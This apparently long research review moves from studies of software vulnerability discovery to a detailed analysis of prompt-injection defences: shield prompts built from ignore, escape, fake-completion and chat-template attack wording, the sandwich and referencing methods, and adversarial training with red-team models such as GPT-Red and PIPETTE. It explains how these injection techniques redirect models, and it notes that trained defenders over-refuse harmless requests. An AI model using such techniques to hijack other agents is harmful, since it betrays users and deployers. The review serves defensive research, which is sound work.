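Rescorla admitted that the data were poor. The database often didn't record which versions of a program had a flaw, and he couldn't measure how many people were looking for flaws or how hard they looked. He found little evidence that searching for flaws was worthwhile, but he did not conclude that it was useless. He suggested moving some effort towards faster patching and recovery. His argument did not cover research into new kinds of flaw.

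In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested his result with better data. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. Its public records contain every change to the code, so they could trace each flaw to the version that introduced it. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 (62%) were already in the code when the study period began.

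Reports of the old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. A model fitted to the data predicted one report about every 42 days by the end, compared with one every 20 days at the start. The model also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave around 40 undiscovered. Progress was slow, since the median old flaw lasted at least 2.6 years after the study began, even though the system's developers were unusually keen to find such flaws.

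The two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest. Rescorla's best case, a half-life of nearly three years, is not far from the OpenBSD median, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Ozment and Schechter had cleaner data and a team that kept looking. They couldn't measure effort either, so part of the fall might have happened only because people lost interest in the old code.

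In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 2020, with 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws from nine years of the Firefox browser. They found that both programs became less vulnerable over time. Lost interest seems a less likely explanation for Firefox, because attackers have good reason to keep studying a popular browser. But they also found that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Flaws in old code do slowly run out if people keep finding and fixing them, but every new feature may add more.

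In a mailing-list discussion of Rescorla's paper, Thor Lancelot Simon replied that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same flaws. Rescorla agreed that this was an open question. Arnold Reinhold argued to Rescorla that organised criminals and hostile governments were probably collecting vulnerabilities for later use, in which case a finder who kept quiet about a flaw would help them.

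Ariel Waissbein gave perhaps the most useful reply to Rescorla. He thought the benefit came when security researchers learned from their mistakes and found conclusive solutions. SQL injection is a good example. Programmers might have gone on fixing vulnerable pages one at a time forever, but enough attacks of the same kind led people to a repair that programmers could use everywhere. Counting the flaws in one operating system would miss most of that benefit.

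### Automatic finding and patching

In all these studies, people searched for the flaws and wrote the patches. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that did both jobs without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in 54 million lines of real open-source code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and patched 25%.

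The 43 patches cover 68% of the planted flaws, or about 80% of those the systems found. Early reports gave lower percentages because the organisers first said there were 70 planted flaws. The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and the average cost was about $152 per task.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They produced patches for 11 of these, all for Java programs according to CyberScoop, although DARPA says the teams did about equally well in the two languages on the planted flaws. Six C flaws is a very small sample, but the result suggests that performance on planted flaws may be a poor guide to performance on real ones.

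According to slides from the organisers, AIxCC, three of the 11 patches came without an input that triggered the flaw. A maintainer who receives such a patch has no attack to reproduce or keep as a regression test, so it is harder to tell whether the patch does anything. The programme's manager, Andrew Carney, saw signs that working out how to trigger a flaw also helps a system repair it, roughly as advocates of exploit-driven patching would expect.

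DARPA's announcement does not include the number of patches that would also have stopped a variant of the attack. An automatic system, like a hurried programmer, can block the demonstration attack without removing its cause, and the contest's scoring also rewarded speed. However, an automatic system can also search millions of lines for repetitions of one mistake, which is tedious work that people often skip.

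AI may also change the answer to Rescorla's question. During DARPA's final, maintainers independently found and patched one of the contest's real C flaws. In 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified vulnerable code matching four of six flaws that the developers of dnsmasq, a small networking program, later fixed. These are only a few cases, and people may have chosen to publicise them because they were striking. But if models tend to find the same flaws, an attacker with a good model will probably find what the defender's model found, and keeping quiet about a flaw becomes much riskier than Rescorla supposed. The attacker can also have a model study each new patch for a variant that the developer missed, so developers have less time to find it themselves.

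## The case for reusing attack wording as a defence

When a developer fixes an SQL injection vulnerability, the attacker's text is kept only in a regression test, outside the product. Chen and colleagues proposed putting attack wording into the product itself to defend against prompt injection. They posted their paper on shield prompts in November 2024 and published it in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Developers have since replaced most of the models in the paper, so its figures are out of date. But the reasoning doesn't depend on a particular model, and it is better than it first sounds.

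Shield prompts would also suit a company that builds on another firm's model, since the company can add a few lines to every prompt without retraining the model.

### Turning the attack around

An attacker wants the model to ignore the original instruction and follow the injected one, and a defender wants the reverse. Chen and colleagues therefore reuse the attack's wording, but put the original instruction where the attacker would put the injected one.

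Reusing attack wording gives the developer some protection against attacks of the same kind. If a model readily follows that wording, attackers can exploit it, but the developer can also use it in a defence. If the model ignores the wording, the defence does nothing, but neither do attacks that rely on it. However, a model could ignore the defence and still follow a different kind of attack that the developer has never seen.

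The developer has some advantages over the attacker. The developer's program assembles the prompt, so it can always put the shield last. It also has the user's exact instruction, which an attacker who plants text on a web page usually has to guess. The developer doesn't have to hide anything, whereas the job applicant has to keep the injected text out of the recruiter's sight. The attacker's main advantage is time, since an attacker who learns about the shield can write the next attack with it in mind.

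### From the sandwich to the shield

Let I be the user's instruction, D the honest data and P the attacker's text (which Kariyappa and Suh called D′). Without a defence, the model receives

I + D + P

The sandwich defence repeats the instruction at the end:

I + D + P + I

A shield prompt, S, goes just before the repetition:

I + D + P + S + I

In the recruiter example, I is the instruction to score a CV, D is the CV, and P is the hidden text asking for approval. In principle, a sandwich and a shielded prompt differ only in S, the attack wording, so comparing the two should show what S contributes.

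The sandwich is one of the simplest defences, and researchers still use it as a baseline. An agent needs it more than once. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, describes a current version in which the program adds a reminder of the original task after every tool response. The reminder has the "user" role, so the model receives it as a message from the user.

Chen and colleagues built four shields, each from a kind of attack that was already public.

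The *ignore* shield is an instruction to disregard the preceding text. The developer uses it to cancel the attacker's instruction, just as attackers use such wording to cancel the user's. With the sandwich, the developer only reminds the model of its task and does not tell it to drop any other. Taken literally, the ignore shield also applies to the CV, which the model still needs to read.

The *escape* shield uses characters instead of a request. Some attackers insert characters that imitate deleting text, and others add blank space, so that the earlier text seems erased or finished. The developer puts the same kind of break between the document and the repeated instruction, whereas the sandwich defence repeats the instruction without a break.

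A *fake completion* attack inserts a made-up reply that makes the user's request look finished, so the injected instruction seems to be the next task. The *fake completion* shield uses the same method to make the attacker's request look finished, so the user's instruction seems to be the next task. The sandwich defence doesn't make the attacker's request look finished, so a model that tries to be helpful may carry out both instructions.

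The *template* shield adds the model's own conversation template to the made-up reply. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one text, in which special markers show where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user or the model. These markers make the made-up reply look like a turn that the model has finished, and the repeated instruction look like a new message from the user. A plain sandwich has no such markers, and its reminder even sits inside the part of the prompt labelled as data in the example from *Robustness via Referencing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares four authors with the one on shield prompts.

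### What happened in 208 cases

Chen and colleagues used 208 cases of direct injection and 2,000 of indirect injection. They worked mainly with small open models from 2024, including Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B.

The injected instructions in such tests can be harmless. *Robustness via Referencing*, which also uses 208 direct cases, gives an example in which the task is to rewrite a wordy sentence and the injected text asks for the capital of France. The attack counts as successful if the model answers that question, even after rewriting the sentence. Questions with short factual answers make scoring easy, but they don't show how a model would respond to an injected instruction that its developer had trained it to refuse.

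The clearest result comes from Llama-3-8B under a "combined" direct attack, which joins an ignoring phrase, escape characters and a made-up reply. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 160 of the 208 cases (76.92%). The sandwich defence, which repeats the instruction, reduced this to 103 cases (49.51%). The ignore shield reduced it to 57 (27.40%), and the template shield to 3 (1.44%).

With 208 cases, some of this could be luck. If the cases are a fair sample of such attacks, the true rate for the template shield is probably between about 0.5% and 4%. The set-up also matters. *Robustness via Referencing* repeats the test of the sandwich defence against the combined attack on Llama-3-8B and reports a success rate of 39.90%, or 83 cases, which is 20 fewer than in the earlier paper. The undefended rate in the later paper is slightly higher, at 79.33%, so a weaker attack can't fully explain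 the difference.

The ignore shield's lead over the sandwich defence shrinks from 46 cases to 26 if we use the later figure for the sandwich, but the template shield's lead is still 80 cases. Luck or a small change in wording is very unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

### Other models and other attacks

Chen and colleagues also tested their shields in the indirect cases, on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and against attackers who could compute a model's gradients or knew its conversation template. They concluded from all their experiments that the shields outperform existing defences. How impressive this is depends on how good those defences were, which *Robustness via Referencing* describes in fairly full detail.

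Its indirect test has 900 questions about short passages, with injected instructions that serve phishing, advertising or propaganda. Under the combined attack, the success rates with no defence and with the sandwich were:

| Model | No defence | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.67% | 49.89% |
| Llama-3-70B | 96.67% | 46.33% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 80.78% | 33.22% |
| Qwen2-72B | 91.67% | 13.11% |
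| GPT-4o | 96.00% | 9.00% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.33% | 16.22% |

The attack was very successful against undefended models of every size, but plain repetition (the sandwich defence) was much more useful on some of the larger ones. Adding attack wording to the repetition cuts the attack's success rate from 50% to almost nothing on Llama-3-8B. It can't reduce the rate as much on GPT-4o, where plain repetition already brings it down to 9%. The case for adding attack wording is therefore strongest on the small models, which a company today would be least likely to trust with its email.

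The sandwich also worked better than the other simple prompts. One of these, a "reminder" placed before the data, warns the model not to follow any instructions in it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the reminder *raised* the success rate of a plain injection from 64.44% to 80.67%, while the sandwich lowered it to 27.67%. Perhaps the warning draws the model's attention to the injected instruction, or perhaps an instruction has more influence when it comes last. Telling a model to ignore something does not reliably help, and a shield prompt may work in large part because of its position.

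StruQ is a tougher comparison, because it trains the model to follow instructions only from the part of the prompt reserved for them. In the later paper, the combined direct attack succeeded against a StruQ-trained Llama-3-8B in 2.40% of cases, or 5 out of 208. The template shield had allowed 3 in the earlier paper. The two results come from separate experiments, so a gap of two cases means nothing, but a few extra lines of prompt put an unmodified model in the same range as a retrained one.

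A shield prompt that matches StruQ has also met a lower standard than people thought in 2024. The researchers had trained StruQ only on plain injections to see how well it would handle unfamiliar ones. On Qwen2-7B it handled them badly, and the combined attack succeeded in 30.29% of the direct cases and 82.78% of the indirect ones. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also found that StruQ makes models considerably worse at general tasks and leaves them vulnerable to existing attacks.

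Prompt-based defences do have the advantage of harming ordinary performance less. In *Robustness via Referencing*, StruQ reduced accuracy on a sentiment-analysis task by an average of 5.77 percentage points across the three small models, whereas the sandwich reduced it by 0.53. On questions about passages, the sandwich slightly improved the performance of two of the three models. Repeating the instruction evidently does little harm. The attack wording is more likely to do so, since a model might obey a request to disregard earlier text, or treat a made-up reply as a sign that the task is finished.

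In the gradient-based tests, a program uses a copy of an open model to calculate how small changes to a piece of text would affect the chance of a particular output. It uses these calculations to search for a string that makes the model produce what the attacker wants. The string is often gibberish to a person. In the later paper, two such methods succeeded against an undefended Llama-3-8B in 92.27% and 60.58% of the direct cases. The sandwich defence cut these rates to 24.04% and 31.25%.

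Such a large drop from such a simple defence suggests that the strings may be fragile. A search finds a string that works in one particular prompt, and adding almost anything after it could spoil the effect. Chen and colleagues don't state whether they ran their searches with the shield prompt in place. If they added it only afterwards, the attacker could not have optimised the strings to overcome it.

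### Do stronger attacks make stronger defences?

Chen and colleagues argue that more effective attacks tend to make better defences when reused. If this is right, defenders benefit from every advance in attacks, because they can copy the new technique to the end of their own prompts.

The Llama-3-8B results partly fit the claim. In the later paper's direct test, with no defence, plain injections succeeded in 100 of 208 cases, compared with 93 for attacks using escape characters, 136 for those using an ignoring phrase and 142 for those using a made-up reply. The made-up reply was the strongest of the three tricks, and the best shield in the earlier paper's row contains one.

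But 136 and 142 differ by only 6, while 57 attacks succeeded against the ignore shield and only 3 against the template shield. A made-up reply isn't a strong enough attack to explain that difference by itself. The conversation template probably accounts for much of it. An attack that used the real template might also succeed far more than 142 times, which would support the claim after all, but then the useful lesson would be about the template and not about attack wording in general.

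The ranking of attacks also changes from test to test. In the later paper's indirect cases, escape characters were more effective than the ignoring phrase on Llama-3-8B (75.11% to 73.22%), though they were much less effective in the direct cases. A developer who wants to copy the strongest attack has to find out which one is strongest for their model and task, and may have to check again after changing either.

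None of the four shields gives the repeated instruction its own user turn without a made-up reply. The sandwich described in *RAISED* does, and comparing it with the template shield on the same cases would fill an important gap. If the two worked equally well, the borrowed attack wording would be unnecessary, and the template shield's success would be due to the markers that separate the user's message from the document. If the template shield did much better, Chen and colleagues' explanation would look considerably stronger.

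New attacks also keep appearing. *TopicAttack* (2025), by several of the same researchers, presents an attack that succeeded against the sandwich defence in about 66% to 84% of cases on small models, but does not test it against shield prompts. A developer could wait for each new attack and then copy its wording, but this would bring back Schell's treadmill, with new prompt text instead of patches.

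### Where the evidence runs out

Chen and colleagues did not design any attacks to beat the shield prompts. Their attackers used tricks that were public before the shields existed, so even the impressive result of 3 cases in 208 was measured against attackers who didn't know what would follow their text in the prompt. The sandwich defence also looked good against such attackers until Nasr and colleagues ran an adaptive search against it, though that doesn't settle how a shield prompt would do.

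Later researchers have mostly not studied the question. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (November 2026), in *MINE*, compared several defences and included an adaptive attacker, but their prompt-based defences were the sandwich, two kinds of warning and a way of marking data. *Robustness via Referencing* also omits shield prompts, even though it cites the earlier paper and shares four of its authors.

Phan and colleagues object to prompt-based defences in general because these defences rely on the model's ability to follow instructions, which attackers also exploit. Chen and colleagues would presumably agree that they set out to use this same ability. The two groups disagree about whether developers or attackers gain more from a model that is easy to redirect. In the 208 cases, the developer gained more, helped by placing the developer's instruction last and using the model's own markers. An attacker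 who had studied the shield might change that result.

Developers who train models to resist attacks may also weaken this defence. Suppose the next version of a model has learned to distrust made-up replies. This helps protect the recruiter from CVs that contain them, but it may also stop the recruiter's own fake completion shield from working. Developers could avoid the problem by training the model to distrust such wording only when it comes from a document, but the model would then have to tell where the document ends, and a model that could do that reliably would hardly need the shield. Software that scans for injections may also flag the shield every time if it scans the finished prompt instead of the CV.

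Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain why their method works. Prompt-based defences share this weakness, and *Robustness via Referencing* concedes that they are difficult to analyse mathematically. A database developer can explain why a parameterised query will stop an attack that nobody has thought of yet, but a developer using a shield prompt can only point to the attacks it has stopped so far, and must rerun the tests whenever the model changes.

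*BASIS* (2026), a paper on predicting when an injection will succeed, notes that defences which change the structure of a prompt need few resources and are easy to install, but their effect varies with the model, the task and the attack. It adds that they give no signal when they fail. If a shield fails on one CV in seventy, roughly the rate in the 208 cases, the recruiter sees only a surprisingly high score for that candidate.

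The experiments also cover only written answers, not agents that use tools. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports a test of the sandwich on agents, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent reads things like emails that may contain an attack. Repeating the user's prompt reduced the attack success rate from 54.53% to 29.89%. It also raised the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed while under attack from 64.27% to 76.39%, presumably because an agent that ignores the attacker is more likely to finish its work. A shield prompt might improve on both figures, and this would be fairly easy to test.

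It might also interfere with legitimate tasks, because an agent sometimes has to act on what a tool returns. In one harmless task from *RAISED*, the user asks the agent to publish a menu, and the first attempt produces an error message containing the correct place to publish it. In another, the agent has to post a summary, but the step for posting it appears only in a tool's output. Two models trained to resist injections failed to post the summary, and neither published the menu in the right place.

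An ignore shield after every tool response could have a similar effect, since it is an instruction to disregard text that may contain the next step. A made-up reply after every tool response would repeatedly suggest that the previous job is over and the user's request is new, so an agent halfway through a payment might start again from the beginning. Neither problem would show up when a model answers a question about a single passage.

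### Letting the model answer, then throwing the answer away

*Robustness via Referencing* takes a different approach to the same weakness. It builds on the observation that, in successful attacks, the model sometimes answered the user, then mentioned a second instruction and answered that too. A shield prompt tries to stop the model from following the second instruction. The later method lets the model follow it, provided the model names the instruction, and an ordinary program then deletes that answer.

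The program splits the document into lines of at most 32 words and gives each line a numbered tag. The user's instruction gets the first tag, in a separate area above the document. The prompt then asks the model to list every instruction it will follow, along with the tag of the line containing that instruction, and to put the answer to each instruction next to it. The program keeps the answer with the first tag and discards the rest.

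In the recruiter's case, the model might produce a score for the CV under the first tag and an approval under the tag for line 14, where the candidate hid the injected text. The recruiter sees only the score. The model has still followed the injected instruction, but the tag on the approval shows which line the instruction came from.

This worked better than any other prompt in the comparison. On Llama-3-8B, the combined direct attack succeeded in 2 of 208 cases (0.96%). It succeeded in 3 of 208 against the template shield, a difference too small to rank the two defences, especially as the results come from separate papers. In the indirect cases, where the sandwich's results varied widely, the highest success rate for any of the five attacks was 4.00% on the small models, 2.78% on the larger open models and 1.89% on the OpenAI models. On a second set of 900 indirect cases, the highest rate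 on the small models was 7.00%.

The researchers tested whether the defence worked only because splitting the document broke up the attacker's sentences. On GPT-4o-mini, splitting alone reduced the combined attack's success rate only from 91.11% to 89.78%, while the full method reduced it to 0.22%, or 2 cases in 900. Line length also made little difference.

The method slightly improved the models' answers to questions about passages, but reduced accuracy on sentiment analysis by an average of 1.53 percentage points. It also needs a model that follows the format. The prompt includes two worked examples, and when the researchers removed them, some of the small models formatted their answers incorrectly and the program discarded correct ones. The experiments cover only written answers. In an agent, the program would also have to catch an unwanted tool call before running it, because deleting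 the text afterwards wouldn't undo a sent email.

The researchers assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence, arguing that most developers keep such details private, and they consider adaptive attacks highly impractical. That assumption is bold because they have published the method's code. They accept that a tag might leak and that an attacker could then try to get the forbidden answer labelled as the legitimate one. To counter this, they choose the tag at random from a list for every request.

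With random tags, none of the five attacks succeeded in more than 0.56% of cases on the three models tested. But these were the same attacks as before, and none of them imitates a tag. The result shows that the defence still works with random tags, but not how well it would work against an attacker who expects them.

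## The case for training models on attacks found by red teams

The defences in the previous section change only the prompt. A developer who controls the model can also use *adversarial training*, which means training the model further on prompts that contain attacks so that it learns to ignore the attacks. StruQ is an early example, but it used simple attacks written in advance, and Nasr and colleagues found that an adaptive attacker can usually get past a defence built on fixed attacks.

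According to OpenAI, human red-teamers and real incidents supply too few attacks for training. A model soon learns the patterns in such a collection but remains vulnerable to other attacks. A model acting as the red team can keep producing attacks and change them as the defending model improves. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red to do this.

### How GPT‑Red and its opponents train

Both sides learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

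Suppose the task is to summarise a user's email. At the start of a round, OpenAI's program picks this task and one of several models to act as the defender. It also picks a place where the attacker may write, such as the body of one message, and a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to a stranger. The attacker, GPT‑Red, typically receives the user's latest request and the original message. It writes an attack, tests it on the defender and revises it based on the result. When GPT‑Red submits a final version, the program discards the drafts, checks that the attack obeys the rules, inserts it in the message and lets the defender continue from there. The program then scores and updates both models.

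GPT‑Red earns a reward if its attack follows the rules and achieves the goal. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing to open the email. Both can fail in the same round, for example if the defender ignores the attack but never writes the summary.

The rules limit GPT‑Red to realistic attacks. OpenAI lets it change one tool response or a few unimportant files, but not the user's request or the files that hold the user's standing instructions. Some rounds also limit the attack's length or require it to match the tool's normal output format. Programs and other language models check each attack, and any attack that breaks the rules scores zero. Without these checks, GPT‑Red could win by rewriting parts of the system that no outsider could reach, and the defender would learn little about real attacks.

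OpenAI adapted most of the practice tasks from ones it already used to train its models for ordinary work, including web browsing, email, calendars and programming. The defender therefore trains against attacks in roughly the kinds of tasks it will later do for customers.

In one OpenAI experiment, an attacking model succeeded more often against a defender when it could learn from each try than when it made the same number of independent tries. The advantage grew with the number of tries.

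OpenAI also compared three ways of supplying attacks to a smaller defending model. One attacker stayed fixed and could not test its drafts, another stayed fixed but could test them, and a third trained alongside the defender. The third produced the most robust defender in the least time. When the two models trained together, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new trick and dropped when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker used plain commands to disregard earlier instructions early in training and later produced elaborate attacks that imitated the defender's own reasoning.

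OpenAI built the full-scale version of GPT‑Red by training GPT-5.5 against a range of OpenAI's past models. This took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent commercial models, making it the largest safety training run any company has described publicly. OpenAI then added GPT‑Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6.

### What OpenAI tested, and who wrote the attacks

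The most useful tests used attacks or tasks that were missing from GPT-5.6's training. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT‑Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out from training one set of tasks from each main area of work, and all programming with an agent. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, all of which GPT‑Red wrote.

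This is better evidence than a test on the training attacks would be, because the model had to resist stronger attacks than any it was trained on. But in the worst case, nearly half the attacks still succeeded. Some of those may be scoring errors, which OpenAI says keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

OpenAI also recreated the conditions of a public competition from late 2025 in which people tried to hijack AI agents. GPT‑Red attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards and could revise its attacks during the test. Its success rate fell with each new model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI ran this test without the extra protections that surround the model in its products, so the rate for a real product should be lower. But the figure is an average over attempts, so a persistent attacker could succeed in a larger share of the scenarios. GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from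 GPT‑Red, which had practised only on earlier models.

The most dramatic result concerns direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI collected these attacks from another attacker it had trained, which specialised in the technique. The two models were released at different times and differ in many ways besides this training. Measuring GPT‑Red's contribution would require training the same model with and without GPT‑Red's attacks. The experiment on the smaller defender comes closest to that.

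People wrote the attacks in two of the tests. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack saved from the 2025 competition. The automatic marker had counted one as successful, but OpenAI checked it by hand and found that it had failed. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to talk a model out of a password. These results matter because the attacks came from outside OpenAI, but the attackers wrote them for other models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

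OpenAI says it also checks whether its models refuse harmless requests too often, but it gives no figures for GPT-5.6 alongside these results. The defender's reward depends on finishing the user's task, which should discourage refusal, but experiments on smaller models suggest that this is not always enough.

### When the better attacker is the worse teacher

OpenAI's argument rests on the assumption that a red team which breaks more tasks will teach the defender more. He et al. tested this with two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, both of which use reinforcement learning to learn to write injections. They ran each tool on 560 practice tasks and saved every attack that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

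They then trained fresh copies of the model on each collection, some with reinforcement learning and others with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce a recorded response, here the actions it had taken when nobody was attacking. The researchers did the same with a small Llama model, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks from a different test set. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by whichever of the three attacks did best. The last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own red team.

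| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced the more vulnerable model in three of the four setups, but the gap was only one or two tasks except in the first setup, where it was 19 tasks to 11. Even that gap could be luck, since chance alone would produce one as large about one time in ten if the two results came from independent samples of 40 tasks.

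The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. The researchers chose these 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The 47.5% hijacking rate therefore doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed in general.

Part of the first gap might also come from caution, since an agent that gives up more often has fewer chances to be hijacked. Without any attack, the unprotected Qwen3-4B completed 60 of 97 ordinary tasks. The copy trained on PISmith's attacks by reinforcement learning completed 59, but the one trained on RL-Hammer's completed only 53. Training on RL-Hammer's attacks may therefore have made the model more cautious as well as more resistant.

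The experiment shows that doubling the number of tasks a red team breaks need not make the defender any safer, which undermines the usual practice of judging a red team by that number. It doesn't prove that a collection with more attacks makes a worse defence.

### Thousands of rewordings

He and colleagues think PISmith's attacks were mostly repetitive. An attacker rewarded for each success has little incentive to look for a second technique once the first one works. It can use the same technique on task after task, and the defender then trains on thousands of versions of it.

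Both tools have features meant to prevent this, but those features measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer earns extra reward for attacks that look unlike its others, and its developers found that it could earn it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith gets a bonus for less predictable wording, but the bonus shrinks once its attacks start to succeed.

To measure how varied the techniques were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A program then reduced the descriptions to a smaller set of recurring techniques, so that a few combined could account for any one attack. Another language model graded how fully these techniques explained an attack from a family that neither tool had produced. The grade was then converted to a score between 0 and 1.

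If a red team keeps discovering useful techniques, this score should rise as its collection of attacks grows. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on the Llama model. PISmith's score stopped rising early and sometimes fell. The fall is strange because adding an attack can't remove a technique already in the collection. He and colleagues suggest that the repeated techniques crowded the rare ones out of the summary. If so, the score partly reflects the method of summarising. Nobody has checked the grades against human judgement, and the researchers accept that they have not shown repetition to be the only cause.

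Some months earlier, He, Wang and colleagues had seen a similar problem. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026), they trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of prewritten attacks and attacks from RL-Hammer. This training lowered the average success rate of attacks the model had not trained on from 33.3% to 19.6%, but it raised the rate for one family of those attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The attacks from RL-Hammer had clustered around two templates.

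*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) shows that a more successful attacker can produce less varied attacks. Damianakis and Psounis sorted attacks using a catalogue of 34 techniques. A rival attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke 84.1% of their scenarios, but its successes covered only 21 of the techniques, and more than 99% of those successes included a claim of authority. Their own attacker, which deliberately works through the catalogue, broke 42.9% of the scenarios and covered 31 techniques. They did not train a defender on either collection, so we don't know which would be more useful for training.

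Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a test on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller Google model. A general attacker with 150 attempts at each scenario failed in 60% of scenarios. When Google allowed only a single technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation, the attacker failed in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique but evidently didn't use it enough, so a red team can report many successes and still miss a model's worst weakness.

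A model trained on repetitive attacks may also learn to detect the wrong features. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found that models given supervised fine-tuning on examples marked as safe or malicious often reacted to superficial features of an attack. Adding a single word common in attacks could raise their refusal rate for harmless requests by up to 50%. When a harmless task came late in the prompt, where injections often appear, refusals rose from below 10% to as much as 90%.

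Those figures mostly count safe requests that the models refused, and are less informative about attacks that they missed. But they are a concern for a developer who wants to combine this kind of training with a sandwich or shield prompt. Both put the user's own instruction at the end, so the model might treat the defence as an attack.

### Two ways to get more variety

OpenAI ran into the same problem when it trained an attacker against a single defender. The attacker often settled on a narrow class of techniques. OpenAI then used many defenders with different strengths, because an attack that works on one may fail on another. In one trial with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded against one did not always work against the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses. OpenAI judged the variety of GPT‑Red's final attacks by reading them,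 so its judgment is not directly comparable with the scores for other tools.

He and colleagues keep one defender and change the attacker's reward instead. Let A be 1 if an attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let E be the score for how well the techniques found so far explain it. The attacker's extra reward is

A × (1 − E)

The attacker earns extra reward only when an attack succeeds and known techniques don't completely explain it. The program updates its list of known techniques during training, so the attacker can't keep collecting the reward for the same discovery.

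With this reward, the PIPETTE red team broke 70.54% of the practice tasks on Qwen3-4B, slightly more than PISmith. The model trained on PIPETTE's attacks by reinforcement learning lost only 8 of the 40 test tasks, while the one trained on PISmith's lost 19. This is the study's best evidence that variety matters, because the two red teams had similar success rates but produced very different defenders. Variety may not explain the whole difference, though, because PIPETTE's collection was also somewhat larger, at 8,299 attacks, and the two tools chose their attacks in different ways.

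The second half of PIPETTE tries to make the defender resist attacks without becoming timid. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the defender's reward is

U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that ignores the attack but gives up halfway scores zero, and so does an agent that obeys the attacker. The score doesn't tell the model which mistake it made.

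PIPETTE therefore also rewards the agent for checking whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. The agent may use information from a tool result, such as an address or a price, but may not take a new goal from it.

The other addition works on single *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. During training, the developer knows exactly where the attack is. The program can therefore work out how likely the model would be to produce each token if someone had told it to ignore the attack (p₊), and how likely if someone had told it to obey (p₋). The token's score is

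log(p₊ / p₋)

A token gets a positive score when it fits the user's task better than the attacker's, and training makes such tokens more likely. Nobody can point out the attack to the agent once it is in use, but by then it should have learned to favor the user's task.

Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks after training with the full method, compared with 60 before any training and 58 after plain reinforcement learning on the same attacks. A gain of three tasks is too small to show that the full method improved the agent, but the training did no obvious harm.

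PIPETTE also did much better than the sandwich defence. Across five kinds of static attack that Qwen3-4B had not trained on, the average success rate was 33.29% with no defence, 17.10% with the sandwich defence and 0.48% with PIPETTE. A company that can only change its prompts would have to accept a rate of around 17%, unless a shield prompt turned out to help agents as much as it helped with written answers.

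PIPETTE was tested against attackers that could rewrite their injections about 250 times. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, it reduced the success rate of the stronger search from 70% to 5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, it reduced the rate from 92.5% to 10%, or from 37 of the 40 tasks to 4. The starting rate was that high even though OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to give some sources of instructions priority over others. On Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE also reduced the share of user tasks completed during the attack from 97.5% to 90%.

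The attacker in these searches was a small model with 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing about PIPETTE. He and colleagues expect that a larger effort might succeed more often. They also ran only one round of attack and training, so they would not have found any weakness that the training created. OpenAI has trained every main model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from successive versions of its red team. A later version could find weaknesses created by earlier training, but only if it tries attacks that exploit them.

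### Stronger attackers and current models

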